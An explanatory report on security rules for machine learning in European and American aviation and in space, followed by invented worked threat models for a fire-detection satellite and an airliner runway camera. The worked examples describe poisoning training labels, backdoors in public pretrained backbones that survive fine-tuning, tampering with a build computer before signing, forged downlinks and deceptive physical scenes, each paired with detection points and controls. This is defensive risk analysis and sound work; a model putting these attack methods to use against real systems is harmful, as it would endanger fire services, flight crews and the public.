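The main industry standard for certifying machine learning is also unfinished. EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE are writing it. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), EUROCAE still listed it as a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

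### Airworthiness security standards

Aviation already has an aircraft security process that does not depend on the new AI rules. In 2020, EASA amended its specifications for large aeroplanes and rotorcraft to cover attacks on their electronic systems. In its guidance, AMC 20-42, EASA recognises the standard ED-202A as a way to comply. RTCA publishes the equivalent American standard as DO-326A.

An applicant that follows ED-202A lists the systems and connections it must protect, then identifies "threat conditions", the effects an attack could have on the aircraft and the people in it. It assesses how an attacker could cause each one, adds controls and gathers evidence that they work. The companion standards ED-203A and DO-356A describe methods for each step. The process is close to the threat modelling described earlier, but a regulator checks the result.

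The standards concern "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". The term includes malware and forged data, so it covers a tampered model file and a false ADS-B message. It excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. A printed pattern that misleads a camera does not clearly belong to either group, because the attacker makes a physical change but the harm comes from how the software processes a genuine image. A security team could treat such a pattern as a physical matter while the safety team treats it as an attack, and neither would assess it. EASA's concept paper helps prevent this by naming evasion as a threat.

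### Part-IS

Part-IS, the EU's set of information-security rules for aviation organisations, is binding, unlike the concept paper. The first of its two regulations has applied since 16 October 2025 to organisations that design or build aircraft and to airport operators. The second has applied since 22 February 2026 to others, including airlines, maintenance organisations and air traffic service providers. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that each organisation must run an information security management system tied to aviation safety.

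An airline has to list what an attacker could affect, assess the risks, deal with those it cannot accept, and detect incidents. If an incident or weakness may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, the airline must report it to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it. An organisation can ask for an exemption from most of these duties if it shows that it poses no such risk to itself or others.

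Part-IS does not name data poisoning or model extraction, but its general duties can cover them. An airline that relies on an engine-maintenance model has to apply those duties to the model if an attack on it could affect safety. In its rulemaking plan for AI, EASA lists the second Part-IS regulation among those it intends to amend, so later versions may be more specific.

The Part-IS rules directly bind approved aviation organisations, which leaves out many companies that handle training data. A contractor that labels images for a detector, or a cloud company that rents out a training cluster, may have no aviation approval. The approved organisation must then identify its connections with such companies and manage the risk, usually through contracts. An airline that treats its supplier's model as an ordinary office service could have complete Part-IS documents and still miss the threat.

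### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA prefers to introduce AI gradually and to use existing aviation requirements and industry standards where they fit. The roadmap sets a direction for the FAA's work but does not create new duties for manufacturers.

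The FAA has long dealt with aircraft network security by writing special conditions for individual aircraft types. In 2024 it proposed replacing these with general rules for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. The proposal covers unauthorised electronic access but has no separate requirements for machine learning, so an applicant would have to treat a poisoned model as one more way to compromise an aircraft.

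The two regulators have worked together on AI. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the members of the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07. Membership does not commit the FAA to adopt the same rules, so a manufacturer that sells in both Europe and the US may have to prepare different evidence for each regulator.

### The AI Act and AI security standards

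Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The high-risk category includes many safety components.

Most of these duties do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules about AI. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. The list of attacks should therefore influence aviation rules, but no final aviation rule contains it yet.

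The high-risk duties have also been postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. An earlier working text from the Council of the EU (2026) cites delays in preparing the technical standards for compliance. The new dates do not set a deadline for EASA, but they reduce the pressure to finish the aviation rules quickly.

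One of those standards is prEN 18282, a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, it covers the same kinds of attack as Article 15 and gives criteria for deciding whether a control is adequate. Those criteria could help with EASA's objective IS-03, because an applicant cannot verify a control without knowing what would count as success.

ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, including protection of training data and records of where models came from. Using standards to comply with the AI Act is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. EN 304 223 is not specific to aviation, so a manufacturer would still have to work out how much protection a detector needs when a missed aircraft could cause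 a collision.

### Rules for spacecraft

No regulator certifies a satellite's software the way EASA or the FAA certifies an aircraft's. Governments license launches, radio frequencies and, in some countries, Earth observation. Detailed security requirements come mostly from the customer's contract or the operator's policy.

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with rules on safety, security and sustainability. Operators would have to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a mission and report significant incidents. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text. Under the Commission's draft, the rules would apply from 2030, so they would not help a team approving a model in 2026.

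In the EU, larger operators of ground infrastructure that supports space services already have binding duties under NIS2, a directive on the security of essential services. After a significant incident, they must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. The directive does not set rules for approving an onboard model.

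ESA and European industry share a set of space standards called ECSS. It includes a standard on security throughout a space system's life and a handbook on machine learning, both published in 2024. The handbook only offers advice. The standard becomes binding when a contract requires it, so two ESA missions could face different obligations.

American policy also relies heavily on voluntary measures for commercial operators. Space Policy Directive 5, issued in 2020, sets principles such as protecting command links and verifying software, and tells federal agencies to encourage their use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has published voluntary guides for satellite operations and ground stations. NASA's own missions must follow a protection standard that includes securing the command link, but its broader best-practices guide is optional. In 2024, the Government Accountability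 Office criticised NASA for having no plan to add more such practices to its requirements for buying spacecraft.

### Aviation and space compared

| Question | European aviation | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve a changed model? | EASA for major changes to a certified aircraft. Approved design organisations can approve minor ones | Normally the operator, unless a contract gives the customer a say |
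| Who must report an incident? | Organisations covered by Part-IS, if flight safety may be at significant risk | In the EU, larger ground operators covered by NIS2. Elsewhere it depends on national rules and contracts |
| Do the rules name attacks on AI? | EASA's guidance does, but Part-IS does not | Catalogues such as SPARTA do, but they are not rules |

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration requires major airlines and airports to report cyber incidents to CISA within 24 hours. This requirement covers the security of their operations and is separate from the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design.

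Retraining a detector can be hard to classify under the aviation rules. It may change all 5 million weights, but whether the change is major depends on how it affects the aircraft, including the aircraft's reliability and operation. The manufacturer may need extensive tests just to show that the effect is small. After an attack, those tests could delay a clean replacement while the aircraft flies without the detector.

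A satellite operator could upload a replacement on the same day. That freedom also makes an attack easier, because an intruder who controls the operator's release system faces no outside reviewer. The operator can add a similar check by requiring approval from a customer or an independent safety team, with an emergency procedure for urgent repairs.

Even in aviation, aircraft certification does not always cover models used on the ground. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggested that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An engine-maintenance model would meet that condition as long as mechanics still inspect every engine at fixed intervals. If the airline stops those inspections because the model has performed well, it is relying on the output directly, and under EASA's approach the model would then need qualification at a level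 that matches the risk.

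## A threat model worked through for a fire-detection satellite

The satellite in this example and the company that runs it are invented. The analysis follows the same steps as the engine-maintenance example, but here nobody can reach the hardware after launch and the model changes every month.

### The invented system

A small satellite carries a thermal camera and a neural network that looks for fires in each image. When the network finds one, the satellite broadcasts an alert with the fire's position and a small image. A receiving station passes the alert to the company, which forwards it to the fire services.

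Each month, the company retrains the network on the ground. It starts from a public backbone, a pretrained image model that anyone can download, and trains it further on archived images with labelled fires. It then signs the new weights and uplinks them.

This example draws on two published designs to keep it realistic. The German company OroraTech has nine satellites that detect fires on board. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OroraTech's best model takes up less than a megabyte and that the company aims to deliver alerts within ten minutes of an overpass. A model that small needs only one pass over a ground station to upload.

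The ground system resembles the one for Mission Persistence, a satellite that the Canadian company Mission Control planned to launch in June 2025. *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company stores images in the cloud, has people review the labels, retrains the model and uplinks only the changed weights. Operators also send a configuration file with each task to select the model and preprocessing settings. An earlier mission sent images down, retrained its model on Earth and uplinked new weights, according to *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (Joukhadar, 2026).

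A model must reach 70% accuracy and run on a copy of the flight hardware before Mission Control releases it. The pre-launch model scored 86.9%, so a retrained model could be much less accurate and still pass. Bonham-Carter and colleagues list no release check for deliberate tampering.

### Missed fires and false alarms

The company counts a fire as missed if the camera could have detected it but the fire service receives no alert within ten minutes, including when someone delays or blocks the alert. A false alarm is an alert for a place with no fire.

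Missed fires rank first because nobody responds without an alert. False alarms waste a crew's time, and frequent ones can lead dispatchers to ignore the satellite's alerts, including those for real fires.

The release test has to count missed fires and false alarms separately, because the share of pixels the model labels correctly can't measure either harm. In OroraTech's training data, fires cover only 0.018% of the valid pixels, so a model that never reported a fire would still label about 99.98% of them correctly.

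Ordinary errors can also hide an attack. Rötzer and colleagues compared the fires OroraTech's model detected in one scene with those detected by VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites. Both systems found the same 103 groups of fires, VIIRS alone found 33, and the model alone found three. About a quarter of the VIIRS detections had no match, although nobody was attacking the model. The model also tends to mistake reflected sunlight for fire, so false alarms caused by an attacker could be blamed on glare.

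### Six attack paths

A landowner who clears forest illegally might want the satellite to miss fires at the edges of plantations. He bribes an employee with write access to the archive, who changes 250 image tiles from "fire" to "no fire". Only about 5,300 of OroraTech's 49,000 training tiles contain any fire, so in a similar archive he would corrupt about one fire tile in 20. The company can first detect the change when it checks the archive's hashes before training, and can then find all 250 tiles by comparing the labels with last month's copy. Labels that were false from the start would pass this check and might go unnoticed until the satellite missed real fires. It would keep missing fires of that kind until the company cleaned the archive and retrained the model.

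An attacker needs control of the publisher's account or the download site to plant a backdoor in the public backbone, but doesn't need access to the company. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors planted in the parts of pretrained robot-control models that fine-tuning barely changes. After the models were fine-tuned on clean data, the attack still worked in an average of 79.8% of tests on real robot tasks. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that backdoors can also survive fine-tuning in image classifiers.

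A provenance check at download can detect only a substituted file. Testing the backbone by itself may also miss a backdoor, since *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents one that fine-tuning activates. Every monthly version would then miss fires whenever the trigger appeared. The attacker would still have to make the trigger visible to a thermal camera. At OroraTech's resolution of 200 metres per pixel, a pattern three pixels wide would be 600 metres across.

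The company could avoid the public backbone by pretraining on its own satellites' images, but it would then depend even more on its own archive. OroraTech pretrains its model this way, which raised average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed fires and false alarms) from 0.551 to 0.689.

Someone who steals a satellite operator's login could disrupt fire detection without knowing anything about machine learning. They could send a genuine command with the wrong preprocessing settings, or tell the satellite not to run the detector. The satellite could then miss every fire from the next pass until the company corrected the settings. Another operator might notice an unexpected entry in the command log. Otherwise, the company may notice only that alerts have stopped.

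The compromised build starts on the computer that converts the trained weights to the satellite's format. An attacker who controls it replaces the weights after the accuracy tests and before signing, so the harmful model gets a valid signature. The company's first chance to detect this is to run the packaged file on another computer and compare its results with the original model's. Small differences are normal; conversion alone changed the average precision of OroraTech's models by about half a percentage point. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor unless the test images included its trigger.

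If the attacker also altered the satellite's software, the satellite's own reports might not reveal the problem. *Silent Subversion* (2026) describes a malicious component that replaced the readings from a satellite's star tracker, the sensor that determines which way the satellite is pointing. The false readings looked normal to ground operators in both format and timing. The satellite in this example might likewise report the expected model hash while running a different model. It would then miss fires or raise false alarms wherever it flew.

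To fake the downlink, the attacker needs a transmitter near a receiving station. The satellite's broadcasts carry no proof of origin, so the attacker can forge alerts or drown out real ones, much as in the laboratory attack on NASA's fire maps. The company can first detect this when a second station receives different data from the same pass. The harm lasts only while the attacker is transmitting, unless false images enter the archive and the company trains its next model on them.

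In the last path, the attacker uses a copied model to prepare deceptive scenes on the ground. The attacker may not need the company's weights, because the public backbone can serve as an approximate copy. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, used public models to prepare small changes to images, then tested those changes on models that other developers might fine-tune from the same starting point. Accuracy fell by 48% on one set of images and 60% on another. However, they altered image files, not scenes on the ground.

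An attacker on the ground could probably cause a false alarm more easily than hide a fire, perhaps with reflective sheets that imitate sunlight on water. Operators would first detect the false alarm by comparing the data with another satellite's, or when the crew sent to the scene reported no fire. The attack would usually affect only one place.

The company ranks the threats by access and consequence together, putting the stolen account first, followed by the poisoned archive and the compromised build. The backdoored backbone comes fourth because its trigger is hard to display, followed by the false downlink and the copied model. This order is a judgement, and a company that let outside contractors edit its labels might put the archive first.

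### Which controls affect which paths

In the table, "prevents" would mean the control stops every version of the attack. "Detects" means it can reveal the attack, and "limits" means it blocks some versions or reduces the damage. Two-person approval covers new models but not routine commands, and the second person tests the packaged file on a separate computer.

| Control | Poisoned archive | Backdoored backbone | Stolen account | Compromised build | False downlink | Copied model |
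|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dataset hashes | Detects | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Provenance checks | Limits | Detects | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect |
| Segmentation | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits |
| Two-person release approval | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect |
| Artifact signing | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
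| Cross-station comparison | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects | No effect |
| Restoration | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect |

None of the seven controls completely blocks an attack path. Signing nearly blocks the stolen-account path, because the satellite rejects any model the company has not signed, but the intruder can still send harmful commands. Segmentation keeps outsiders away from the company's exact weights, but they can still download the public backbone.

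Restoring a backup usually limits the damage if the company can tell which backup is clean. It fails against the backdoored backbone if every saved version was built on the same download, so the company should keep one older model built on a different backbone, even if it is less accurate. Against the false downlink, restoration and provenance records help only to remove false images from the archive.

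Some useful controls are missing from the table, including downlink authentication, which the company would have to build in before launch. Weber and Franke suggest guarding the land around ground stations and monitoring it for suspicious radio signals. Shigol and colleagues recommend comparing onboard results with results from the ground. If an alert arrives with an image, the company can run the same model on that image and check whether it finds the fire. This would expose a forged alert attached to an ordinary image, but not one with a convincing false image.

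### Signing alone, and with a second control

If signing is the only control, five paths remain fully open and the stolen account remains partly open. The poisoned archive, backdoored backbone and compromised build lead to a harmful model that the company signs itself. The false downlink and the deceptive scene work without changing the model.

Two-person approval makes three of those five paths harder. A reviewer runs the packaged model on a fixed set of past fires and compares the results with last month's. If the set includes fires at plantation edges, the reviewer can see that the new model now misses them. The attacker then has to find a change that the test doesn't cover. Approval doesn't affect the other two paths, the false downlink and the copied model.

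Comparing alerts with another satellite service could reveal the effects of an attack through any of the six paths. NASA's FIRMS can report hotspots within three hours of an observation, according to *Securing Heterogeneous Network (HetNet) Communications for Wildfire Management* (2025). That is too late for a ten-minute alert, but the comparison could expose a bad model on its first day. About a quarter of detections may have no match on an ordinary day, so one missing fire would prove little, but ten missing fires at plantation edges, with normal results elsewhere, would justify an investigation.

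### The same method for a runway camera

The second invented system uses a camera on an airliner to find the runway and estimate the aircraft's position from it. Its weights stay fixed between approved releases, which might be a year apart.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a similar design. The developers fine-tuned an existing image network to locate points on the runway and added a check adapted from satellite navigation, where a receiver tests whether its measurements agree. The camera system can reject a point that doesn't fit the others. But if a printed pattern made the whole runway look slightly wider, the points could still agree on a wrong distance. The backbone path and the deceptive scene are therefore both still relevant.

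On an aircraft, the main way for an attacker to change the system is through maintenance access, not a stolen operator account. Technicians at many airports can load software or remove equipment, whereas nobody can visit the satellite. A bribed technician could install an older signed model with a known fault, or lend the avionics box to someone who wants to copy its model.

Copying the model matters more here than for the satellite. Aircraft approach the same runway from nearly the same direction, so an attacker can prepare a pattern for a known view. Because the weights are fixed, the attacker also has months to test the pattern on a copy. The satellite's monthly retraining might undo some of an attacker's work, though patterns that fool one model often fool similar ones.

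The crew can catch errors that a fire service would never see. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that two pilots, instrument landing systems and GPS currently support a landing. If the camera loses the runway, the pilots can use the other aids or abandon the approach. A small, plausible position error is more dangerous, especially near the ground, where they have only seconds to notice it. The crew's protection would weaken if airlines moved to a single pilot. For the satellite, the company worries most about alerts that never arrive.

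Certification adds an outside review before each release, so an attacker has fewer chances to introduce a poisoned model. It also slows repair if no earlier approved version is sound. Once approved, a harmful model could reach the whole fleet and stay there for months.

For the runway camera, the deceptive scene therefore ranks first instead of last, followed by maintenance access, then the compromised build and poisoned data. The false downlink has no direct equivalent, but the team would have to assess false navigation signals, because an attacker could use them to make other instruments' readings match the camera's error.

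### Risks to accept and reasons to start again

Even with all seven controls and the FIRMS comparison, the satellite company would have to accept several risks in writing:

- The backbone may contain a backdoor that the company's tests do not trigger.
- Two employees may collude to approve a harmful model.
- An attacker may hide a single fire among the satellite's ordinary misses.
- Someone may stage a false alarm, and a crew will have to respond before anyone can check it.
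- When only one station receives a pass, a forged alert may go unnoticed.
- Poisoning may have begun before the oldest saved version, leaving no clean model to restore.

Each acceptance should have an expiry date. The company should also show the list to the fire services, because they and local residents would suffer most of the harm. A fire service that knows about these gaps has a reason to keep its lookout towers and not to treat a lack of alerts as proof that there is no fire.

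Shigol and colleagues advise reassessing after major retraining, which could mean twelve full reviews a year for this company. A short monthly check would be more practical, as long as it confirms that only the archived images and the resulting weights have changed. The company should reopen the full analysis if it adopts a new backbone, labelling contractor, receiving station or build computer. It should also do so after an unexplained hash mismatch, a lost key, a cluster of missed fires in one region or a newly published attack on a similar model.

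A change in how customers use the alerts should also prompt a review of the threat model, even if the satellite stays the same. If a fire service began sending water-dropping aircraft automatically, without a dispatcher checking the image, a false alarm could endanger a flight crew instead of just causing a wasted drive.
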